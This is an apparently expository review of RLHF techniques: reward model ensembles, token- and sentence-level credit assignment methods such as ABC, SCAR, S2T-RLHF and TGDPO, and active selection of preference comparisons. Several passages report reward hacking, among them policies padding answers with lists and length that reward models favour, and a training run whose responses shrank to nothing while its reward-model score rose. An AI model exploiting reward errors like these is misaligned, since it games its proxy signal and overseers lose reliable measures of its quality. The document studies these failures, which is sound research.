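An ensemble of reward models can only detect errors on which its members disagree. Suppose each model's error has an individual part and a shared part, each with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the individual part to 0.45 but leaves that of the shared part at 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a policy trained on a growing ensemble approaches the one trained on the true reward if the errors average out to zero. If the members share errors, the policy continues to exploit them however many members the ensemble has.

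Reward models trained on the same human labels appear to share many errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models on human comparisons of summaries, using best-of-n sampling and a larger reward model as the judge. The win rate over the original policy was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with one whose members came from different pretraining runs. How the members' scores were combined made little difference. These results cast some doubt on the design that saves computation by having all members share one model, because it loses the diversity in pretraining that helped most.

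Despite these gains, reinforcement learning still produced some failures. About 8% of the helpfulness responses in the preference data contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. In a separate task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members of an ensemble disagree about close decisions but not about responses far from the training data, where they all extrapolate in the same way.

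The judge can make the same errors too. A language model not trained on the preference data detected more overoptimization than the larger reward model did. Coste and colleagues may have reported better results partly because their labels came from a gold model with random errors added, and averaging removes random errors.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) still lists shared failures as a limit on ensembles. Correcting them takes information that the original labels lack, such as judgements of the long or list-filled responses that the policy has begun to produce. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of pausing to collect such labels and retrain the reward model. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with the same $a$ and $b$ each time, their reinforcement learning curve becomes

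$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Four rounds instead of one would add $1.39\,bd$ to the gold score. This gain grows with both $b$ and $d$, so it is largest where overoptimization is worst. However, the formula assumes that distances add up across rounds, and it must fail once the rounds become very short.

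## Dividing one verdict across a long response

A reward model gives one score to a complete response, although the policy generates the response one token at a time. Credit assignment means working out which parts of the response contributed to that score. Several methods divide the score among tokens, phrases or sentences so that the policy can learn faster without more human labels.

### One score for hundreds of choices

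Reinforcement learning treats writing as a sequence of actions. The state $s_t$ contains the prompt and the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token, $y_t$. In a response of $T$ tokens, the reward model's score $R$ is assigned at the last token, and the reward at every earlier token is zero. The KL penalty applies at every token, but it does not show which tokens improved the score.

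PPO and similar algorithms move the policy's parameters in roughly this direction:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,g_t, \qquad g_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t), \qquad A_t\approx R-V(s_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the change in parameters that makes token $y_t$ more likely. $V(s_t)$ is a running estimate of the final score, and the advantage $A_t$ is the actual score minus this estimate. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the estimate is poor, most tokens in a response have advantages with the same sign. If a 200-token answer gets a low score because of one wrong date, training makes the other 199 tokens less likely too.

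These undeserved changes average out over many responses, but longer responses need more averaging. In the simplest case, the advantage is a constant $A$. Each $g_t$ averages zero given the preceding text, so the cross terms vanish and

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}A\,g_t\Big\|^2 = A^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|g_t\|^2$$

The variance therefore grows in proportion to length. If a single token determines the score, the useful part of the gradient stays the same size regardless of length. A 240-token response then needs about five times as many samples as a 48-token one for the same precision.

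Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews at four fixed length ranges, from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. At the longer lengths, ordinary RLHF became unstable, and the policy often became good and then deteriorated, although the successful runs did about as well as those with short reviews. Dividing each review's score equally among its tokens kept training stable at every length. The researchers did not search extensively for better settings, and such settings might have prevented some of the failures.

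Equal division helps because it puts some reward close to every token, even though it contains no information about which tokens matter. PPO usually gives less weight to rewards that arrive much later. With the decay setting of 0.95 that Chen and colleagues use, a reward 100 tokens away has a direct weight of only 0.6%, so early tokens depend on $V$ to carry information back from a reward at the end of the response.

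### When dividing the score leaves the best policy unchanged

Most of these methods replace the single final reward with

$$r_t = m\,c_t + (1-m)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t = R$$

where $c_t$ is the credit for token $t$ and $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ is 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. The setting $m$ is the fraction of the score to redistribute, so $m=0$ is ordinary RLHF. The rewards add up to $R$ whatever the credits are. Every response therefore keeps its total reward, every policy keeps its average reward, and the best policy stays the same. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, prove this for their method.

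Chan and colleagues rely on a more general result that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, called potential-based shaping. It assigns each state a number, the potential $\Phi(s)$, and adds the change in potential to the reward at each step. Without discounting, the additions telescope:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)$$

For example, potentials of 0, 3, 1 and 0 add 3, −2 and −1 to successive rewards, and these additions sum to zero. The starting potential depends only on the prompt, so if all finished responses have the same potential, shaping adds the same total to every response to that prompt and cannot change which policy is best. A bonus for every extra sentence would break this condition, because longer responses would finish with a higher potential.

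A further complication arises when the credits depend on the finished response. PPO credits a token only with rewards that arrive with it or after it, on the assumption that it can't affect earlier ones. Suppose a 100-token answer has its score divided equally among its tokens, and a bad final token lowers that score from 1 to 0. The final token's own reward falls by only 0.01, because the other 0.99 comes off earlier tokens. The proof shows which policy is best under the redistributed reward, but it doesn't guarantee that PPO will find it.

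### Attention weights from the reward model

When a reward model processes a response, its attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the representation behind the score. The method of Chan and colleagues, attention-based credit (ABC), takes these weights from the last layer, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescales them to add up to one over the response. If $\alpha_t$ is the resulting weight, the credit is

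$$c_t = \alpha_t R$$

If a three-token response has a score of 2 and its tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, their shares of the score are 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6. The reward model has already calculated the weights, so dividing the score adds little computation. However, the policy and reward model must use the same tokenizer so that their tokens match.

The weights are never negative, so every token's credit has the same sign as the total. If a response with a positive score contains a harmful sentence, that sentence gets positive credit too. Cao and colleagues also show an example where ABC gave much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words.

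Chan and colleagues tested ABC on film reviews, Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data, using a 7-billion-parameter policy for the helpfulness data. On film reviews, ABC matched ordinary RLHF's best reward in fewer than half the steps. Compared with ordinary RLHF, ABC raised average reward during training from 7.21 to 8.32 on reviews, from 9.03 to 9.18 on summaries and from 5.78 to 6.55 on helpfulness. Dividing the reward equally across the response raised the helpfulness average to 6.44, achieving 86% of ABC's gain, so most of the benefit there may have come from spreading the reward at all rather than from how ABC divides it. On reviews, equal division did worse than ordinary RLHF.

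An automated judge preferred ABC's helpfulness responses to those of ordinary RLHF 69.3% of the time. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a smaller difference in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*. After correcting for length, the win rate against the starting model on helpfulness was 48.7% for ordinary RLHF and 51.4% for attention-based credit. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, the rates were 57.6% and 61.4%. The two studies used different comparisons, but gains of about three and four points suggest a more modest benefit than 69.3% does.

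### Shapley values over segments

SCAR, the method of Cao and colleagues, estimates credit by removing parts of a response and scoring what remains. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Suppose an answer about a medicine has three segments:

- A: "Take the tablets with food"
- B: "because they can irritate an empty stomach"
- C: "I hope this helps!"

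The reward model scores A alone at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 0.1. It scores A and B together at 0.6, A and C at 0.3, B and C at 0.1, and the whole answer at 0.7. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in score when that segment is added, taken over every possible order of adding the segments.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
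| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.4** | **0.2** | **0.1** |

The explanation in B is worth nothing alone but adds 0.4 once the advice in A is present, and the two segments share that joint gain equally. The three credits add up to 0.7. In general, for a set $P$ of $N$ segments, the credit for segment $i$ is

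$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$S$ is a set of segments that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for a text that keeps only those segments and leaves the rest blank. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the segments in $S$ come before $i$. Each segment receives its credit at its last token. Unlike ABC, SCAR can give negative credit to a segment that lowers the score.

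Exact calculation needs a score for every subset of segments, so three segments need 8 scores and 20 need more than a million. Cao and colleagues use an approximation that arranges segments in nested groups and adds or removes other groups as whole blocks, so the number of scores grows with the square of $N$. For longer responses, they use phrases or sentences as segments instead of tokens. On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens and 7 with phrases. The rewards were similar, though they compared only one run of each.

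| Average reward on test prompts | Ordinary RLHF | Equal division | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpfulness | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Equal division hurt performance on the helpfulness task here, although Chan and colleagues had found it almost as good as ABC with the same code. Part of the conflict may arise because they reported averages during training, while these results come from the finished policies. Automated judges preferred SCAR to ordinary RLHF on 61.2% of summaries and 56.3% of helpfulness responses, and to ABC on 60.3% and 54.9%.

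The credits depend on scores for texts full of blanks, which are unlike the complete responses that the reward model learned from. They also depend on the zero point of the reward scale. Preference labels don't determine that point, and SCAR sets it by giving an empty response a value of zero. Adding 3 to every other score in the example would add 1 to each segment's credit, enough to make a slightly harmful segment appear useful. A good estimate of $V$ can remove much of that offset during training.

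### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen and colleagues argue that dividing a response's score too finely can make training less stable. People judge claims and sentences, while the effect of a single token on a noisy reward model's score may be mostly accidental. Their method, S2T-RLHF, first divides the score among sentences, then makes limited adjustments within each sentence.

To estimate a sentence's influence, the method deletes one word at a time to make up to three altered versions. It records how much each deletion changes the score and the sentence's hidden representation. A regression then summarises these changes in a vector $v_i$. Shares come from a bargaining rule that finds positive coefficients $b_i$ satisfying

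$$u_i=\sum_j (v_i^\top v_j)\,b_j, \qquad u_i b_i=1, \qquad \omega_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

Sentence $i$ gets the share $\omega_i$. If two sentences have perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 1, their shares are 75% and 25%. Only the length of each vector matters in this case, so a sentence that strongly lowers the score can still get a large positive share.

A small network, trained along with the policy, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. If $w_t$ is the final share of token $t$ and $\bar w$ is the average share, the token's advantage is

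$$A_t = A\big[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t/\bar w)\big]$$

where $A$ is the advantage for the whole response, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and the clip keeps any token from having an extreme weight. This formula rescales the advantage instead of redistributing the reward, so the equal-total proof does not cover it.

Deleting words and rescoring the response takes up most of the added time. Chen and colleagues measured all the methods on the same hardware, with a 9-billion-parameter policy.

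| Method | Seconds per training step | Increase over ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 11.67 | |
| ABC | 13.24 | 13.5% |
| S2T-RLHF | 21.18 | 81.5% |
| SCAR | 26.98 | 131.2% |

In a separate test with a 2-billion-parameter policy, GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. S2T-RLHF won 58.1% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF, lost 28.4% and tied the rest. Against SCAR it won 45.6% and lost 35.3%. But when a reward model judged the 9-billion-parameter policies on adversarial prompts, S2T-RLHF lost to SCAR more often than it won, and it also lost to ABC on two datasets about toxic language.

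The bargaining rule may contribute little to the method's performance. The full method won 53.3% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF, while a version that gave every sentence an equal share won 51.4%.

Some evidence suggests that S2T-RLHF makes training more stable. In a single illustrative run at a high learning rate, the training rewards of ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while S2T-RLHF remained steadier. Over three runs at normal settings, the training objective changed less from step to step with S2T-RLHF than with ordinary RLHF, but the reported spread was much larger than the averages.

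### Token weights within DPO

DPO has no separate score to divide, but its implicit reward is already a sum over tokens in which every token counts equally. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, change those weights. They first train a model with ordinary DPO, then use it to calculate a reward for each token:

$$\hat r_t = \beta'\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

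where $\beta'$ is the penalty strength from that first run. A second run starts again and replaces the implicit reward $h_\theta$ in the DPO loss with

$$h_\theta^{\pm}(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1\pm a\,\hat r_t)\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

using the plus sign for the preferred response and the minus sign for the rejected one. The constant $a$ controls how much the weights vary. With $a=0.5$, a token with $\hat r_t=0.4$ gets a weight of 1.2 in a preferred response and 0.8 in a rejected one. A token with $\hat r_t=-0.4$ in a preferred response has a weight of 0.8, so training still pushes its probability up, only less strongly.

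The derivation drops a term that no longer cancels once the weights differ. Zhu and colleagues justify this by proving that the term does not affect which policy is best for a given pair. But the term varies across the pairs in a dataset, so keeping it would have changed how much each pair influences training. The practical loss is therefore better seen as a reasonable weighting scheme than as an exact solution to the original problem.

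The main added computation is the initial DPO run. In four experiments with models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, was 1.7 to 6.2 points higher than with DPO. Gains on the harder Arena-Hard test ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 points. On a third test, MT-Bench, one model's win rate fell from 46.3% to 45.0%. Reward models labelled the training pairs, so the results do not show how the method handles human judges' errors.

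TGDPO was also less sensitive to training time. When Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss levelled off, DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 41.7% to 30.7%, while TGDPO's was 43.9%. The quality of the DPO model that supplied the token rewards mattered surprisingly little. Models with win rates of 34.8% and 41.7% led to TGDPO win rates of 42.8% and 43.9%, respectively. The token rewards may be robust, or much of the gain may come from something other than their accuracy.

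### Faster learning from the same evidence

All these methods calculate credit from models that people's verdicts on whole responses, or another model's labels, have already shaped. Let $H$ stand for what people want, $\mathcal{D}$ for the preference labels, $P$ for the pretrained models and $c$ for the credits. Information theory sets a limit on any such calculation:

$$I(H;c\mid P)\le I(H;\mathcal{D}\mid P)$$

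$I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another, here beyond what the pretrained models already contain. The credits can make existing information easier for PPO to use, but they cannot add information about human preferences that was missing from both the labels and the pretrained models. Chan and colleagues therefore say that equal division adds no information, though it stabilised training on long responses.

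The proof that the best policy stays the same also holds when the reward model is wrong. In the Shapley example, "I hope this helps!" gets a credit of 0.1. If people don't value the phrase and the reward model has only learned to associate it with good answers, the total should have been 0.6. No way of dividing 0.7 can reveal the error, and SCAR would reward the policy for the phrase at the exact point where it appears.

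More serious mistakes carry over in the same way. If a reward model fails to detect a dangerous dose, the sentence containing it can get positive credit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that redistribution cannot correct errors or biases in the original reward. Chan and colleagues warn that more efficient training could worsen overoptimization. They did not see this in their experiments, but they did not study it fully.

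Independent judgements are therefore a better test than the reward, and these methods do less consistently well on them. Koo and colleagues also tested credits from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Compared with ordinary RLHF, SHAP raised the win rate on helpfulness from 48.7% to 54.0% but lowered it on UltraFeedback from 57.6% to 53.8%.

### Asking people to mark the errors

People can supply the missing information by marking which parts of a response are wrong and what kind of error each contains. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argues for this approach because overall comparisons are hard when responses mix different kinds of faults. One answer may contain a false claim while another omits something important, and a single choice between them records neither problem.

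Suppose a response has ten sentences, and each independently has a 10% chance of containing an error. Marking the faulty sentences provides up to 4.7 bits of information, and sorting the errors into three equally likely types adds about 1.6. A comparison provides at most one bit. Annotators' mistakes would reduce these figures, but the marks also contain information that no calculation can recover from a single choice. For instance, an annotator could correct the reward model's error by marking "I hope this helps!" as irrelevant.

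Marks don't show how to weigh a false claim against an omission, so developers still need a rule or further judgements to turn the marks into a reward. Marking also takes longer than choosing between responses, and writing critiques can take longer still. Koo and colleagues describe detailed human annotation as expensive and prone to high disagreement. If marking a response takes five times as long as making a comparison, it has to provide more than five times as much useful information to be the better use of an annotator's time.

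## Choosing which comparisons to collect

Developers can also get more from ordinary comparisons by choosing them well, without asking annotators to do more. They can collect labels all at once, in a few large rounds, or continuously while the policy trains, and they must also choose which pairs of responses to show people. Many studies change both the timing and the choice of pairs, so it is hard to tell how much each one reduced the number of labels needed.

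### One round, several rounds or a continuous loop

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, define three schedules. In offline RLHF, the starting policy writes every response, and training begins only after people have judged them. In periodic RLHF, developers collect some of the labels, train a new policy and use it to write the responses for the next round. In online RLHF, both the reward model and the policy change after every small batch. Their batches contained 64 comparisons, and a periodic round lasted 400 batches. With 200,000 labels, people would judge responses from one policy in offline RLHF, eight in periodic RLHF and 3,125 in online RLHF.

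Developers of early chat models collected comparisons periodically. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies roughly once a week, then had crowdworkers compare responses from the new policies. Their own reward models rated many more responses as high-quality in the later comparisons than in the earlier ones, and crowdworkers also preferred the resulting policies. To rule out other explanations, the researchers ran further experiments with the dataset size and training settings held fixed. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Meta, which also collected weekly batches for *Llama 2*, began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training mixture throughout.

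Old labels become less relevant as the policy improves. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the initial model's responses mostly have low rewards, so a reward model trained on them becomes unreliable at higher rewards. For example, early labels might teach a reward model that a finished answer beats one that stops halfway. Once the policy always finishes its answers, those labels no longer help to rank them. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues found that a reward model trained on labels of a policy's own responses ranked those responses better.

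More frequent updates require more computation. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses large batches because updating a language model after every comparison takes a lot of computation. Asghari and colleagues observe that periodic RLHF improves as the rounds get shorter, but each round trains a new reward model and policy from scratch. Their online method adjusts the existing models instead.

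Better coverage is only part of the benefit of online collection. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) saved all the data from an online run, shuffled it and gave it to an offline algorithm. This gave the offline algorithm the same coverage as the online one, but it improved very little. The order of the data therefore seems to matter, perhaps because a comparison is most useful while the policy still produces responses like the ones being compared. The sampling doesn't have to be exactly on-policy, so collecting comparisons in rounds of moderate size may keep much of the benefit.

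### Covering the features with D-optimal design

Experimental design is a branch of statistics about choosing measurements that pin down unknown quantities efficiently. To apply it to preferences, researchers usually assume a linear reward. Each pair then has a vector $z$, the difference between its two responses' features, and a margin $\theta^\top z$, the difference between their rewards. After some labels, the total information about the weights $\theta$ is

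$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the judge of pair $i$ prefers the first response. This resembles the coverage matrix $\Sigma$ in the error bound of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, except that it adds the comparisons up instead of averaging them and weights each one by its Fisher information.

D-optimal design chooses pairs that make the determinant of $H$ as large as possible, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. Adding one pair with weight $w=p(1-p)$ changes the determinant as follows:

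$$\det(H + w\,zz^\top) = \det(H)\,\big(1 + w\,z^\top H^{-1}z\big)$$

The best next pair is therefore the one with the largest $w\,z^\top H^{-1}z$. Suppose a reward has two features, accuracy and tone, and the labels so far provide 100 units of information about accuracy and 4 about tone. If $w=0.25$, a pair that differs by one unit in accuracy raises the determinant by 0.25%, while one that differs by one unit in tone raises it by 6.25%, so D-optimal design picks the second pair.

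A related criterion, G-optimal design, reduces the largest uncertainty about any pair's margin. Both criteria depend on how uncertain the margins are, but not on whether that uncertainty leaves doubt about which response is better.

### Combining uncertainty with near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that this omission wastes labels. They aim to predict the preferred response in every pair, so only the sign of each margin matters. The table shows three invented pairs.

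| Pair | Estimated margin | Uncertainty | Plausible range | Uncertainty minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | ±2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | ±1.0 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.05 | ±0.1 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 |

A rule that seeks the widest range picks pair A, even though its first response is almost certainly better. A rule that seeks near-ties, often called uncertainty sampling, picks pair C, which the existing labels have already measured precisely. Zhao and Jun's rule picks B because it chooses the pair with the largest value of

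$$D(z) - |\hat\theta^\top z|$$

where $D(z)$ is the uncertainty and $\hat\theta^\top z$ the estimated margin. This is the amount by which the range must shrink before it excludes zero.

The rule can save many labels when a few pairs are much harder than the rest. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated pairs, one with a small margin $\epsilon$ and the rest with a margin of 1. A rule based only on uncertainty spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs. Zhao and Jun show that, ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while their rule takes $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 labels for the uncertainty rule and 200 for theirs.

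They also give a more elaborate algorithm with a general guarantee. The guarantee's main term is within a constant factor of the minimum number of labels any method needs, although the constant grows quickly as preferences become more one-sided. The guarantee requires data whose selection didn't depend on earlier answers, so the algorithm finishes by collecting a fresh label for every comparison it chose. This adds considerably to the number of labels needed.

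Their goal is also narrower than what RLHF needs. A policy trained under a KL penalty depends on the size of the reward gap as well as its sign. If a reward model ranks a pair correctly but gives it a margin of 5 when the true margin is 1, the policy will favour the better response far too strongly.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contain real human choices. They kept a Gemma 2 language model frozen, trained only a linear layer on top of it, and selected pairs in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the model predicted held-out choices more accurately when trained on pairs chosen by the rule than on pairs chosen by any of five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design did well early but improved slowly after that. Near-tie sampling started slowly and eventually almost caught up with the simpler rule.

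They then used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models, used as judges, scored the responses chosen with the new rule's reward model higher than those chosen with any of the five alternatives. The advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Collecting only near-ties can work poorly. In a simulation with 100 pairs, Zhao and Jun gave 40 of them small margins and made those 40 differ along one shared direction. Near-tie sampling kept selecting these 40 pairs, which provided little information about the other directions. It did much worse than every other method, even after 20,000 labels.

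### Where reward models disagree

Because the matrix $H$ is hard to calculate for a full neural network, many methods instead look for pairs on which the members of an ensemble of reward models disagree. This idea, called query by committee, dates from 1992.

Disagreement helps to separate two reasons for a 50–50 prediction. Suppose every member gives the first response a 50% chance of winning. They agree that the pair is a near-tie, so another label would teach them little. If half the members predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is also 50%, but one group must be badly wrong and a label would help to show which. With $K$ members, the information expected from one label is

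$$I = h(\bar p) - \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K h(p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction of member $k$, $\bar p$ is the average prediction, and $h(p)$ is the number of bits in a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$. This gives zero bits for the agreed near-tie and 0.53 bits for the pair that divides the ensemble. The variance of the predictions gives the same ordering, at 0 and 0.16, and is easier to calculate.

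### A tenfold saving in a simulated test

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined online updating with this kind of selection. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and they had 200,000 training prompts. In place of human judges, they used a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It calculated the Bradley–Terry probability for each pair and drew a choice at random with that probability, so the labels contained errors.

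Each cycle of the online loop has four steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the simulated judge chooses between two of the 16.
3. The training code updates the reward model with the 64 choices.
4. The policy trains on the new reward model's predictions for the judged pairs and for the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. It then does the same with 64 more prompts that have no labels.

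The last step lets each label influence many more responses than the two the judge compared. The researchers also tried updating the policy without a reward model. The best version of this approach did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than the full loop.

Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number $\epsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the policy's parameters move in the direction

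$$\Big(p_\phi(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

apart from a KL penalty. Training uses each pair in both orders. If the reward model gives $y$ an 80% chance of winning and there is no nudge, $y$ gets a signal of 0.3 and $y'$ gets −0.3. With $\epsilon=0.05$, a value chosen here for illustration, the signals become 0.35 and −0.25.

The paper shows that the nudge works but doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that lowering a response's probability doesn't determine where that probability goes, and some of it may go to incoherent text. The nudge slightly strengthens the updates that raise a response's probability, which keeps more probability on responses the policy writes. Other remedies, such as lowering the learning rate or returning to a policy saved before the collapse, gave worse results.

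The KL penalty also differs from the usual one in that it holds the policy near a moving average of its own recent parameters instead of a fixed reference policy. The policy can therefore change a lot over many updates, as long as it doesn't change too abruptly.

To choose pairs, the researchers gave the reward model an ensemble of 100 small networks that share its main body and add less than 5% to its parameters. Each member sums a network with fixed random values and another that learns from the labels. The random parts keep the members different where there are few labels. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, and the method sends the judge the pair with the highest variance in predicted preference:

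$$(y_1,y_2)=\arg\max_{y,y'}\ \mathrm{Var}_{k}\big[\sigma(r_k(x,y)-r_k(x,y'))\big]$$

One prompt asked whether a remark about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", and a choice between those two shows which reading of the remark the judge prefers.

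With fewer than 20,000 labels, the complete method matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. Part of this tenfold saving came from the online loop, which did much better than offline RLHF even with randomly chosen pairs, and the rest came from choosing pairs by variance. Asghari and colleagues describe both gains as enormous but give the tenfold figure only for the complete method.

The comparison with random pairs tests selection fairly cleanly, because the two online versions otherwise work almost identically. The comparison with offline RLHF tests timing less cleanly, because the online loop also has the nudge and trains on the best and worst of 16 responses, while the offline method trains on random pairs without a nudge.

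The same simulated judge supplied the labels and calculated the win rates, so the result shares the main limitation of gold-model experiments.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only 1 million labels to match offline RLHF with 1 billion, a saving of 1,000 times. They fitted this curve to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels:

$$w(n) = 1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

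The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the curve crosses 50%, and $b$ sets how quickly the remaining losses disappear. If the efficient method has constants $a_e$ and $b_e$ and the offline method has $a_o$ and $b_o$, the two win rates are equal when the offline method has

$$n_o = a_o\Big(\frac{n}{a_e}\Big)^{b_e/b_o}$$

labels. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at 1 million, $b_e/b_o$ must be about 2.2. If the ratio were 1.8 instead, the saving at 1 million would be about 230 times. A modest error in fitting the curves would therefore change the headline figure considerably.

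The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. It assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison, although other experiments suggest that RLHF can level off earlier. The thousandfold saving therefore depends on untested parts of both curves, unlike the tenfold saving, which the experiment measured.

### A null result in online DPO

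A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, reported that active selection gave no consistent gain in online DPO. They trained four policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, using 10,000 examples for each task. Their judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to models in the GPT-5 family.

The selection method first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable. From the pairs for those prompts, it then picks the ones with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. The measure of unpredictability, as written, sums over tokens, so it may also favour prompts with long answers.

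Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, policy and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows five combinations. The last two columns give the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, on seven benchmarks of general ability.

| Task, policy and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
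|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Qwen3 1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma 2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Helpfulness, Qwen3 1.7B, Skywork | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, Llama 3.2 3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

The second row shows the main benefit of selection. With random pairs, some training runs collapsed, and their benchmark accuracy fell sharply. In one run with Gemma and the Beaver reward model, the average response shrank from 206 characters to nothing, yet the win rate by that reward model's scores rose above 70%. Selection prevented several collapses on the harmlessness task, but it was not a reliable safeguard, because the selected pairs led to a collapse in the last row. Each average covers only three runs, so one collapse can change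 it greatly.

Selection also made each cycle of collecting labels and updating the policy take 20.2 times as long, at 181 seconds instead of 9. That delay matters a lot when a model supplies the labels almost instantly, but it would matter much less with people. At two minutes per comparison, a batch of 64 takes a person more than two hours, so three minutes of computing would be worthwhile if it saved even a few labels. This form of selection didn't save any, which is a stronger argument against it than the delay.

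### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in many ways at once.

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs selected | Those on which 100 reward estimates disagree most | Those with the largest predicted gap, on unpredictable prompts |
| Separate reward model | Yes, updated after every batch | No |
| Policy | 9 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion, training only a small set of added parameters |
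| Judge | One simulated judge with random errors | Several reward models and GPT-5 models |
| Training prompts | 200,000 | 10,000 per task |

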